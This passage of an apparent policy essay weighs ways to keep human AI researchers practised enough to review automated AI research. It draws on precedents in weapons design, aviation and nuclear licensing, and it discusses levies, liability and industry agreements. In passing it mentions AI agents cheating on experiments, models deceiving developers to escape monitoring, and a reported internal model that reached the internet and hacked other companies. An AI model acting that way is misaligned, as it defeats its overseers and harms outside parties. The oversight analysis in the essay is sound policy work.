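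The programme received $69 million in fiscal year 2025 and $70 million in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. A separate law passed in 2025 added $80 million. The department's tables give two different figures for its 2027 request, $153 million and $175 million. The regular $70 million for 2026 was about a third of 1% of the weapons budget, or 2.1% of the part for research and engineering. Designers also gain experience from other work, such as subcritical experiments, which use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

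This budget line gives design practice some of the protection that training on the ships in Japan lacked. A laboratory manager who is behind on another weapon can't simply divert the money to it, and Congress can see if NNSA asks for less. Congress also has a reason to fund skills that may never lead to a product, because it wants other countries to believe that the United States could respond to a new threat. By contrast, few of an AI company's customers would pay more for its models if its researchers could work without AI.

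It is much harder to tell whether the practice is enough. Ten years after the law passed, the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argued that some critical skills had already atrophied. It said that extending the life of an old warhead exercises only a limited set of skills at a time, so designers need to work on prototypes or new weapons. It thought a properly responsive system was still years away, perhaps a decade. Much of the relevant work is classified, so outsiders can do little to check whether the programme was too small, began too late or worked better than this account suggests.

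Practice can also become a way to get new weapons. A team learns by designing a realistic prototype, but it also moves a possible weapon closer to production, and a rival country may not believe the prototype is only for training. This is a serious objection to the programme, and recent changes make it stronger.

*U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA is following Congress's instruction to combine the programme with related work in a new office for rapid and advanced capabilities, partly to deliver new nuclear weapons faster. The budget request for the office is $499 million. Its component parts received $305 million in 2026, including $160 million from the separate 2025 law. Another budget line, worth $100 million in its first year, suggests there may be three new weapon designs. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security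 Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* reports that some members of Congress have raised the growth in spending and the work on new warheads as oversight issues.

Supporters could reply that real projects provide the best practice. NNSA expects to start producing the W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, in the mid-2030s. By then many younger designers will have followed a weapon from early design to production, which few of their predecessors had done by 2005. But the budget will also have shifted towards the skills needed to deliver weapons quickly, and these may not include the patience to question a simulation that everyone hopes is right.

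An AI company's practice programme could change in the same way. Managers would find it easier to defend sessions in which researchers designed a promising new training method by hand than sessions in which they looked for faults in an experiment that had already passed its checks. The first kind might even speed up research, but it would leave the company less able to notice that an agent had cheated.

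### Reviving a skill after dropping it

Some skills are easy to bring back. For centuries naval officers used celestial navigation, finding their position at sea by measuring the angles of the sun and stars. Once satellite navigation was reliable, the US Navy cut back this training and the Naval Academy dropped it from its required courses. The Navy brought it back in the 2010s, largely because an enemy might jam the satellite signals or attack the computers that use them. New students at the academy got a few hours of training, which taught them only the basics.

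The revival was cheap because textbooks and tables already covered the method, and anyone with a sextant, an accurate clock and a clear sky can check their calculated position against a satellite receiver. Teachers were also available, as the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had kept teaching celestial navigation because its graduates needed it for their licences.

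Some research skills could probably come back almost as easily, such as using a debugger or writing a simple training script. Judging whether a surprising result is real is more like weapons design, because people learn it over years of making mistakes and working out why. A company that lost this ability would need somebody to teach it again. If all the leading AI companies had stopped doing research by hand at about the same time, they would have to look for teachers among retired researchers and in universities, where people might also have handed this work to AI.

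## What could a rule for AI developers require, and how would it be checked?

If some research skills take years to rebuild, a government might want companies to maintain them in advance. Other fields have tried several ways of doing this:

| Precedent | Who is bound | What is counted | Who checks | What follows a failure | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline recency requirement and proficiency checks | Airlines and pilots | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days, plus regular checks | Check pilots, overseen by the FAA | The pilot can't carry passengers until she requalifies | Airlines, then passengers through fares |
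| FAA advice on flying by hand | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody, unless an airline studies its own data | Nothing | Airlines, in workload and some added risk |
| Recertification of US medical specialists | Doctors who want to keep a certificate | Test results and points for activities | Private boards | The certificate eventually lapses | Doctors, mostly in time |
| US mammography rules | Doctors who read mammograms, and their clinics | 960 examinations in 24 months | Inspectors, using clinics' records | The doctor stops reading alone until she catches up | Clinics, though the cases are normal work |
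| Certifications of Navy ships in Japan before 2017 | Ships' crews | Demonstrations of each kind of work | The Navy itself | Commanders could approve a waiver and sail | Taxpayers |
| Nuclear reactor operators' licences | Operators and plants | 56 or 60 hours on shift each quarter, plus a yearly operating test | Plants, with federal inspectors on site | The operator first works at least 40 hours under supervision | Plants |
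| Stockpile Responsiveness Program for weapons designers | The nuclear weapons agency | Design work done, rather than anyone's skill | The agency and Congress | No fixed penalty | Taxpayers |

The rules for pilots, mammogram readers and reactor operators all block something the employer wants until the person is back in practice. AI research has no equivalent, because US law doesn't require a qualified person to approve an experiment or a training run. A rule would first have to reserve some task for qualified people, such as approving large training runs or accepting the results of safety tests.

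Those three rules are also fairly cheap, because the required practice is mostly normal work, which unaided practice at an AI company is not.

### Five things a rule could count

The estimates below of how much practice slows research use the earlier middle case, in which the speed of human work limits half of the research cycle and AI makes each hour of that work four times as productive.

Hours of unaided practice are the easiest to count. If everyone spent 2% of their time practicing, the company would lose about 3 days of progress a year, or 14 days at 10%. But an hour of typing familiar code would count as much as an hour of tracing a fault, and a researcher in a hurry will choose the easier one. Some people will also cheat, as about a third did in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, even though they had no release deadline to meet.

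A rule could instead count results reproduced by hand. Suppose each researcher had to redo four of the company's recent results a year without AI, at three days each. That would take 4.8% of a 2,000-hour year and delay progress by about 7 days, less whatever the company gained from the mistakes people found. But the researcher already knows the answer, so she can stop looking for errors once her number matches the agent's, or copy the agent's code with a few changes. An auditor could make both harder by choosing the results at random and altering some beforehand. But nobody can redo a training run that occupied thousands of chips for weeks, so for the largest experiments a researcher could redo only the analysis.

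A proficiency check measures what a researcher can do, while she and the company decide how to maintain her skill. Someone whose skill doesn't fade needn't practise. Testing everyone for two days a year would delay progress by about one day, plus any time spent preparing. A company could drill its staff on the kinds of fault it expects in the test. It could also have a few strong reviewers take the test and then sign off everyone else's work without reading it.

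The fourth option is to require a minimum number of qualified staff for a given volume of AI research, much as a reactor needs a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. This could slow a company far more than practice does. Wilmers and colleagues found that interactive agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as employees. If a fifth of the employees were qualified, agents would work 30 hours for each hour a qualified person worked. A limit of ten agent-hours per qualified hour would force the company to triple its qualified staff or stop two-thirds of the agents' work.

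The volume of agents' work is also hard to define. Agent-hours fall when a faster model does the same work in less time, and lines of code depend on how wordy the model is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. And a company could meet any ratio by employing qualified people who never look at the agents' work.

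Readiness reporting alone would take almost no research time, since a few people could compile the reports. But a company would grade itself, as American military units do, and could describe its staff as ready without testing them. The reports would still be useful if they began before any mandate, because they would show what changed afterwards. The FAA had no such record when it advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand.

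Requiring both a modest number of practice hours and a proficiency check looks more promising than any of the five options alone. The check gives researchers a reason to use the hours well, and the hours make it harder to pass just by cramming every six months.

### A sample rule with numbers

Consider a company with 1,000 researchers and engineers. A rule might set these terms, though nobody knows the best values:

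- **Staff covered:** the 200 people who may approve large training runs, accept safety-test results or change the software that monitors AI agents.
- **Practice share:** 18 hours of unaided practice each quarter, or 3.6% of working time, at least half of it spent looking for faults in real experiments.
- **Test interval:** a one-day check every six months. Each person examines 20 short experiments without AI, ten of them with a planted fault. She must find at least six faults and wrongly reject no more than two sound experiments.
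- **Consequence of a lapse:** anyone who misses the hours or fails the check can't approve anything alone until she makes up the hours or passes a retake. If fewer than 160 of the 200 are up to date, the company can't start another large training run.
- **Waivers:** a named senior executive may postpone one person's practice or check by up to 30 days and must report each case. Only the regulator may allow longer.
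- **Review date:** each year the regulator drops any skill that no longer adds anything to the AI checks. The whole rule expires after three years unless the government renews it.

Practice and testing would take 88 hours a year for each of the 200 people covered. The total, 17,600 hours, is about what nine full-time employees work in a year. That is just under 0.9% of the working time of all 1,000 staff, and it would set progress back by about 1.2 days a year. If everyone else's work had to wait for those 200 people, the delay would rise to about 6 days.

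At the earlier value of $20 million a day, the programme would pay for itself if the catastrophe it might prevent cost more than about $12 billion, or $61 billion in the slower case. The threshold was $140 billion when everyone practised for half a day a week. The two lower figures assume the smaller programme improves a reviewer's chance of catching a serious error by the same 10 percentage points as the larger one, which it may not.

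A test with ten planted faults measures one person's skill only roughly. A reviewer who can find 60% of such faults will miss the pass mark 37% of the time, and one who can find only 40% will reach it 17% of the time. Allowing one retake cuts the stronger reviewer's chance of losing the right to approve work to 13%, but raises the weaker reviewer's chance of keeping it to 30%. A regulator could therefore rely more on the results for all 200 people than on any individual's score, and treat a first failure as a reason for more practice.

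The company might also shrink the group that has to be tested by letting only 20 people approve anything. They would pass their tests but have only a few minutes for each decision. The rule would need to set a minimum size for the group, or a minimum amount of review for the most important decisions.

The annual review should measure how many faults people find that the AI checks miss, rather than who finds more faults overall. Suppose AI reviewers find 900 of 1,000 planted faults and practised people working alone find 500. The skill is still useful if those people found 30 of the 100 faults the AI missed, but if they found only one, the regulator should probably stop requiring practice in it. The regulator should run this comparison itself, because the company saves time if a skill is found to be obsolete and the researchers may gain status if it isn't.

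### What outsiders could see

Logs can provide a partial check on unaided practice. An AI company runs its agents on its own systems, so its logs can show whether a researcher called a model during a session she recorded as unaided, but not whether she used a rival's chatbot on her phone.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways of measuring the automation of AI research and its effects. They didn't design them for a practice rule, but several would help to check one:

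| Measure | What the company would record | How feasible Chan and colleagues think it is | What it could show about practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Time spent on each activity, tracked by software | Moderate | Whether people took the time |
| Retrospective checks of oversight | Defects in AI-generated work, how people reviewed it and when anyone found the defects | Low to moderate | Whether human review catches real errors |
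| Tests of oversight with deliberate sabotage | Share of staged attempts that the company's checks catch | Low to moderate | Whether people notice an agent that cheats, if they review alone |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A survey after each major decision | Low to moderate | Which decisions depend on people's judgement |
| Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | How many people could act as a fallback |
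| AI permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Where the company still relies on a reviewer |

Requiring permission lists and headcounts is practical now, because companies already decide what AI agents may do and keep staff records. But a permission list shows only official policy, and a person who must approve each change may do so without reading it.

Measuring how researchers spend their time would require new software, which could use AI to classify what is on their screens. The proposed categories separate writing and debugging code from directing AI assistants and reviewing their output, so adding one for unaided practice should be easy. Privacy is a harder problem, since few people want their employer to record their screens all day. A company could limit tracking to practice sessions, but it would then learn less about how much time researchers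 spend reviewing AI output.

Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. For a practice rule, the mean alone could mislead. If 40 of 200 people practised for a fifth of their time and the rest never did, the mean would be 4%. Publishing the share of people who met the required minimum would be better.

Retrospective checks would test more directly whether a rule achieves its purpose, but they are harder to carry out. A company would randomly sample code changes, experimental analyses and records of how someone monitored a training run. For each one, it would note whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped and what defects were found later. People can usually agree on what counts as a bug, but they may disagree for years about whether an analysis was wrong.

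Serious errors are also too rare to show quickly whether practice works. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% catch rate and a 40% one, a company would need about 360 known faults for practised reviewers and about 360 for unpractised ones, which is a good reason to plant faults instead of waiting for real ones.

Chan and colleagues recommend that confidential reports to government start with AI use in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. None of these shows what researchers can do without AI, so a practice rule would also need to require test results. The government could then publish industry totals, but totals conceal little about each company when there are so few. If there were only three, each could subtract its own figure and learn the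 sum of the other two.

It would make sense to publish, for each company, how many people were covered, how many were up to date and how many waivers were granted. Results on missed faults should probably go to the regulator in confidence, because publishing them would give companies a reason to look less carefully for faults in their own reviewing.

Fist and colleagues oppose legal mandates to disclose general measures of research automation but support mandates on how companies manage risks. A report on reviewers' practice fits the second category fairly well, because it describes a safeguard and reveals little about how the company trains its models.

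Someone outside the company also has to check the figures. Chan and colleagues warn that figures collected by companies may be hard to verify and suggest using independent organisations with a standard method. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that claims about AI safety currently rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. A reviewer's test would be worth little if the company could choose an examiner known for easy questions.

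*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could inspect practice records and hold a few tests at short notice with little extra work. They would be working for the companies they audit, so the government might need to choose the auditors or set the tests.

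### What existing law covers

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers a company's internal research. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes risks that arise when a developer builds or uses a model itself, as well as when it releases one. The definition covers only risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

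Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Chan and colleagues point out that these risks include a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company could meet that duty by describing its monitoring software. The law doesn't require it to show that its reviewers could find a fault without AI.

SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise binding. If a company wrote a practice programme into its framework and then ignored it, the state could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company could avoid the penalty by leaving practice out of the framework, or by revising the framework and publishing its reasons. Under the earlier assumption about the value of research time, $1 million is worth little more than an hour of progress, so losing the right to start a training run would be a far stronger reason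 to comply.

Under the law, large developers also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California could invite them to add figures on practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements SB 53 will have consequences elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

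New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks that apply to models used only inside the company. But Fist and colleagues find that neither the act nor SB 53 requires disclosures specific to automated research, including indirect signs of how well people oversee it. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, including employees who reasonably believe their company is breaking the law. If practice were mandatory, that protection could cover a researcher who reported that her team was faking its practice hours.

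Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as centering on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Toner, Beers and colleagues had noted earlier, in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), that the transparency rules passed by then didn't focus on signs of research automation.

The European Union's AI Act has more rules about the people who oversee AI, but mostly for other settings. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, notice problems and override them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". That is close to what a rule on keeping researchers in practice would need. But the Act's high-risk list covers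 uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and doesn't include agents that write training code for AI companies. The Act also exempts research and development on models before they go on the market.

In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment to the Act had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. So even the competence requirement for other industries is at least a year away.

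Article 4 of the original Act required companies that supply or use AI to do what they could to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission later proposed that governments should only encourage this, which put the duty back under negotiation as part of the 2026 amendment. The outcome makes little difference to research skills, because literacy here means knowing enough to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Someone could know all that and still be unable to find the flaw in an experiment.

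Software that tracks whether researchers practise could itself count as high-risk under the Act, which lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. A company with researchers in Europe might then have to appoint a competent person to oversee the tracking software, even though it would have no such duty for the research itself.

### What the US bills would add

Three serious bills on frontier AI are now before Congress or in draft, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force.

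The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with human skill. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers together would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

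A regulator could reasonably decide that oversight isn't meaningful if the overseer can't follow the work, and might then require practice or a test. Or it could settle for a minimum number of human approvals, which a company can provide even if no one keeps their skills up. The bill would also place government evaluators inside companies to test models, and they would be well placed to test reviewers too.

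*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill setting minimum standards that states may exceed, with civil penalties and emergency powers. Most measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in June 2027, that would be December 2028, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have fully automated AI research.

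The FRONTIER Act relies more on companies' own frameworks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the first version went to House committees on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that version gave the regulator 180 days to set minimum requirements for those frameworks, which had to cover decisions about internal use. It also provided for licensed independent organisations to verify compliance. Fist and colleagues write that developers would have reported confidentially on catastrophic risks from internal use and disclosed critical incidents within 72 hours. The minimum requirements could have included reviewers' competence, but Trahan's summary doesn't list it. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

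The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could ask for evidence of reviewers' skill at that point, but much of the research would already be over.

Other proposals focus on what models do. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. A draft described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* would require yearly reviews of frameworks that cover internal use. The draft's definition of a critical incident excludes cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which are among the cases where a practised reviewer would be most useful.

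Some lawmakers want bans. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A ban on full automation would keep people in charge of research for longer, which would make their skills more valuable, but it wouldn't give them any practice.

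None of these proposals is known to require researchers to practise without AI or to pass a test of what they can do alone.

### Objections to a rule

The objection that rules burden careful companies most is true of a rule nobody checks, because careful companies give up research time while their rivals can simply report that they comply. It is partly true of SB 53, since a company that promises more in its framework has more commitments it could violate. A rule that bound every large developer from the same day, with outside tests, would put careful companies at much less of a disadvantage. Fist and colleagues include avoiding a systematic disadvantage for cautious companies among their five criteria for policy in this area. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can even if they dislike the effects, so some managers might welcome a rule that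 also slows their rivals.

Smaller developers would still find the rule harder to meet. A company with 100 researchers might have to qualify 40 of them instead of 20, because it needs people to review training runs, safety tests and monitoring software. The original version of the FRONTIER Act let the regulator raise the size thresholds so that the law covered only developers whose work posed catastrophic risks. A practice rule could let the regulator do the same.

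A rule might also preserve skills that nobody needs. This is a serious problem for required hours, which could have researchers debugging by hand long after AI can do it perfectly, but less so for a test built from the company's recent experiments, because the questions change as the research does. Lawmakers could leave the list of skills to the regulator, but even 180 days is a long time in this field. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks this autumn. The sample rule's yearly review might be too slow for some skills, so the regulator would need the power to drop a skill between reviews.

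There is also a risk of dropping a skill too early, because AI checks may do well on planted faults and still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant. A regulator could require the company to keep 10 or 20 people in practice after exempting the rest. This would be a very small burden and would leave someone to teach the skill if the company needed it again.

The last objection is that companies would move research abroad. That seems unlikely for a delay of one to six days a year, since moving hundreds of researchers would take far more time than it saved. Companies would be more likely to move if a staffing ratio stopped two-thirds of their agents. A company might also leave its researchers where they are and have a foreign office approve its training runs. To prevent this, the rule could apply to any large developer that sells its models in the country, wherever its reviewers work.

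That wouldn't reach foreign rivals who sell elsewhere. If the American lead is several months, six days a year won't decide the race, but they could matter if the lead is only a few weeks. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. Fist and colleagues recommend using the existing US–China talks on AI to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability. Those guidelines could include practice for human reviewers, but this would be hard to verify, because an inspector can count the chips in a foreign data centre more easily than she can find out whether the people working there could spot a faked result.

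## Could payments, liability or an agreement among companies replace a mandate?

Without a mandate, a government could still pay AI companies to keep their researchers in practice, make them liable for errors that practiced researchers might have caught, or buy AI only from companies that meet a standard. Companies could also publish how they keep their researchers in practice, or promise one another that they will.

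### Public money

A training levy charges every employer and returns the money to those that train. Suppose each AI company paid $30 million a year and got it back if it ran the programme in the earlier sample rule. The programme takes about 1.2 days of research time, worth $24 million at $20 million a day, so the company would be $6 million better off running it than forfeiting the levy. But if a release is close and a day of research is worth $50 million, the programme costs $60 million, and the company would do better to forfeit the levy. The levy therefore has the least effect when the race is closest, unless the government sets it far above the usual cost of practice.

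Britain has had a large training levy since April 2017. Employers pay 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million. Those in England have had two years to reclaim the money, but only to train apprentices. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 in 2016–17 to 376,000 in 2017–18. Other rules changed at the same time, so the levy may not explain the whole drop.

Some employers relabelled training they already provided. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found in 2019 that some had replaced existing schemes, such as graduate training in accountancy, with apprenticeships. Reform, a think tank, concluded in 2018 that almost 40% of the approved apprenticeship standards didn't fit the historical or international definition of an apprenticeship. Until 2021, employers could use levy money to pay for a manager's MBA.

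Apprentices also had to spend at least a fifth of their working time training away from their normal duties, but the audit office found that the government had little assurance that they did. To get its refund, an AI company could similarly record an afternoon of reading logs with an agent's help as unaided practice. Paying for test results instead of hours would prevent most of this misreporting, but the company would also be paid for people who would have passed anyway.

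A government could also pay in computing power. Fist and colleagues suggest that CAISI contract directly with frontier companies, for example to subsidise computing for their alignment teams. Under Redwood Research's formula for research progress, a company running the sample programme would need about 1% more computing power for experiments to make up for the lost time. If the company spends $5 billion a year on experiments, the extra computing power would cost $50 million, about twice what the lost time is worth. Cash would be cheaper unless the company can't get more chips at any reasonable price.

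A third use of public money would be to employ a reserve of practised researchers outside the companies. They could train all year without slowing any company down, and review companies' riskiest experiments when needed. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have at least 184 staff and $84 million a year, which is about $457,000 per person, and to place some of the staff inside frontier companies. Fist and colleagues didn't propose this as a way to preserve research skills, but at the same cost per person, a reserve of 50 would cost $23 million a year.

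The reserve would need access to real experiments, and its members would know each company's code less well than the people who work on it daily. Companies would also try to hire the reserve's best members. A government might accept this if the recruits kept reviewing AI work, but a company would probably ask them to direct AI agents instead.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company treat harm to outsiders as its own loss, but only up to the amount it can pay. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. In the earlier example, an error does $1 trillion of damage and the company can lose at most $100 billion. Even if a court awarded victims the full $1 trillion, the company would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of it, so the larger award wouldn't change the company's reasoning.

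On those numbers, practice is still worth $200 million a year to the company, which would justify the $24 million sample programme but not a $280 million one, so liability could work for a small programme. But the executives would have to believe that a court would hold the company responsible. Victims would need to prove, possibly years after the race had ended, what went wrong inside the company and that more careful review would have prevented it.

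Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic, so that a company pays while it still can. OpenAI's agents recently hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a court decided that such an incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, it could add $100 million to the award. But the court would have little basis for choosing 1 in 10,000 over 1 in a million, which would add only $1 million.

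Insurers could reward practice more directly, and one has done so in medicine. CRICO, which insures doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals, began offering lower premiums in 2001 to anaesthetists who trained in a simulator, and later extended the idea to obstetricians. A 2021 study of 292 obstetrician-gynaecologists insured by CRICO found that their malpractice claims fell from 11.2 to 5.7 per 100 doctor-years after simulation training. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to the training, and claims may have been falling for other reasons. But an insurer with thousands of claims can at least check whether trained doctors cost it less.

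An insurer of AI companies would have almost no claims to learn from, and it would have reason to offer a large discount for practice only if it covered large losses. If practice prevents a catastrophe in one year out of 500, an insurer that covers the first $1 billion of damage saves an average of $2 million a year, so it wouldn't offer a bigger discount than that. It would need to cover at least $12 billion before a discount could pay for a programme that costs $24 million a year. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower.

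Nuclear power has a bigger pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each US plant buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all reactor owners contribute, for a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would cover under 2% of a trillion-dollar loss, but it would give each company a financial interest in how good its rivals' reviewers are. The nuclear industry already acts on that interest through its mutual insurer, which bases premiums partly on ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also runs the accreditation of operator training.

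AI companies could set up something similar, but the nuclear plants also had to follow federal training rules. Their owners also mostly sold electricity in different areas, so they had little reason to want one another to fall behind.

### Government contracts

A government can also refuse to buy from companies whose reviewers are out of practice. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a fifth of that were profit, the $40 million would pay for about 20 months of the sample programme, but only about two months of a programme in which everyone practises for half a day a week.

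Defence contractors have had to meet cybersecurity standards for years, but at first the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. Its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors didn't consistently follow the standards. That year the Pentagon announced a certification scheme, with outside assessors for more sensitive work, and it began putting the requirement into contracts in November 2025. Six years is far too long for AI research, although an agency could move faster if only a few companies had to comply.

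With so few suppliers, though, the Pentagon would find it hard to carry out the threat. If none of the leading companies met the standard, it would have to use weaker models or grant a waiver, and the Navy's experience with expired certifications suggests that the Pentagon would often grant the waiver. A condition on government purchases is more likely to work if one company already meets it and the others have to catch up.

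### Letting researchers compare employers

Competition for staff can lead companies to protect skills, but only if researchers can tell which companies do. Fist and colleagues recommend that companies publish how their human research staff and their use of AI are changing, and how often people review or intervene in each type of task. They want employees to press their managers for this disclosure. A company could also publish how many hours its reviewers practise and how many of them pass an outside test.

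Employees have some influence. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that industry leaders endorsed slowing down in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's dangers. The resignation followed a summer of alarming incidents, so the endorsement can't be attributed to the resignation alone. But a company that could lose its best reviewers over their working conditions would have a reason to advertise good conditions.

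Researchers would have to trust the published hours, which a company could inflate as easily as a refund claim. Investors might also see practice as lost output. Huamani and Chan describe Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards record stock-market listings, though OpenAI has said it won't list this year. A listing could make the figures more reliable, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, but it could also make managers less willing to report that their researchers spend time working slowly.

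### Promising to practise if rivals do

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. The letter says that the world may need to buy time, partly to strengthen oversight, but that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Its request for government help with pacing AI development doesn't mention keeping researchers in practice.

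Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This comes close to a conditional commitment, a promise that binds a company only while its rivals keep the same promise. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a related escape clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

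Two companies could make such a promise about practice. Say that both consider half a day a week for everyone, which costs 14 days a year. Of the $20 million that each day is worth, $15 million comes from the company's position relative to its rival and $5 million from having its own models sooner. Practice saves each company $200 million a year in expected losses, as before. Compared with a year in which neither practises, a company gains or loses:

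| | Its rival practises | Its rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **It practises** | Gains $130 million | Loses $80 million |
| **It doesn't** | Gains $210 million | No change |

The company is $80 million better off without practice, whatever its rival does. But if both go without it, each misses out on $130 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is also how Axios describes the choice between racing and slowing down.

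An agreement is easier to keep when it is repeated. If an auditor reports every quarter, a company that stops practising gains an extra $20 million before its rival finds out. Once the rival stops too, both lose the $32.5 million a quarter they were gaining from the agreement. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the company expects the race to last even one more quarter after its rival stops, but it does pay if the company expects to automate its research fully before anyone can respond.

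On these numbers, a company would gain from running the sample programme alone, even at a cost of $24 million, so there is no dilemma. A company that doesn't run one may not have compared the costs and benefits, or it may think practice does less good. If practice raised the chance of catching a serious error by 1 percentage point instead of 10, it would be worth $20 million a year. That is less than the programme costs a company acting alone, but more than the $6 million it costs when its rival practises too. Neither company would then run the programme alone, but an agreement would lead both to run it.

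Companies should find it much easier to agree on a small amount of required practice than on a pause. A company that secretly worked through a six-month pause would gain about 180 days on its rivals, while one that skipped the sample programme for a year would gain about one day. If rivals discovered after three months that a company was skipping the programme, they would have lost roughly seven hours. Anthropic points out that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate. Companies could start practising on an agreed date without settling when a model has become too dangerous.

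Practice would be harder to observe than training runs. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, but a large run still uses a lot of electricity and thousands of chips, whereas a cancelled practice session leaves almost no trace. An auditor could test reviewers at every company at short notice instead of relying on time logs, and tell the other companies only whether each company had passed. Companies might tolerate some doubt about the result because so little research time is at stake.

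When he signed the July letter, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. An agreement to keep researchers in practice would let companies try out an auditor and a complaints process before anything as large as a pause depended on either.

### What competition law allows

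Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into that group because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

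Felstead compares ways of organising a pause. A company that stops on its own raises little legal concern but achieves little. A formal agreement among companies carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though a failed test at one company would still halt work at another. The notices, checks and penalties that make an agreement effective also help a plaintiff prove it exists.

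Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. The US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A company that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damages.

A practice agreement would probably be easier to defend than a pause, since each company could still develop and release whatever it liked, and the agreement would look more like a professional standard. But executives would have to justify it carefully. The best commercial argument for a shared requirement is that every company loses the same amount of time, and a plaintiff could quote that as evidence of a plan to slow down together.

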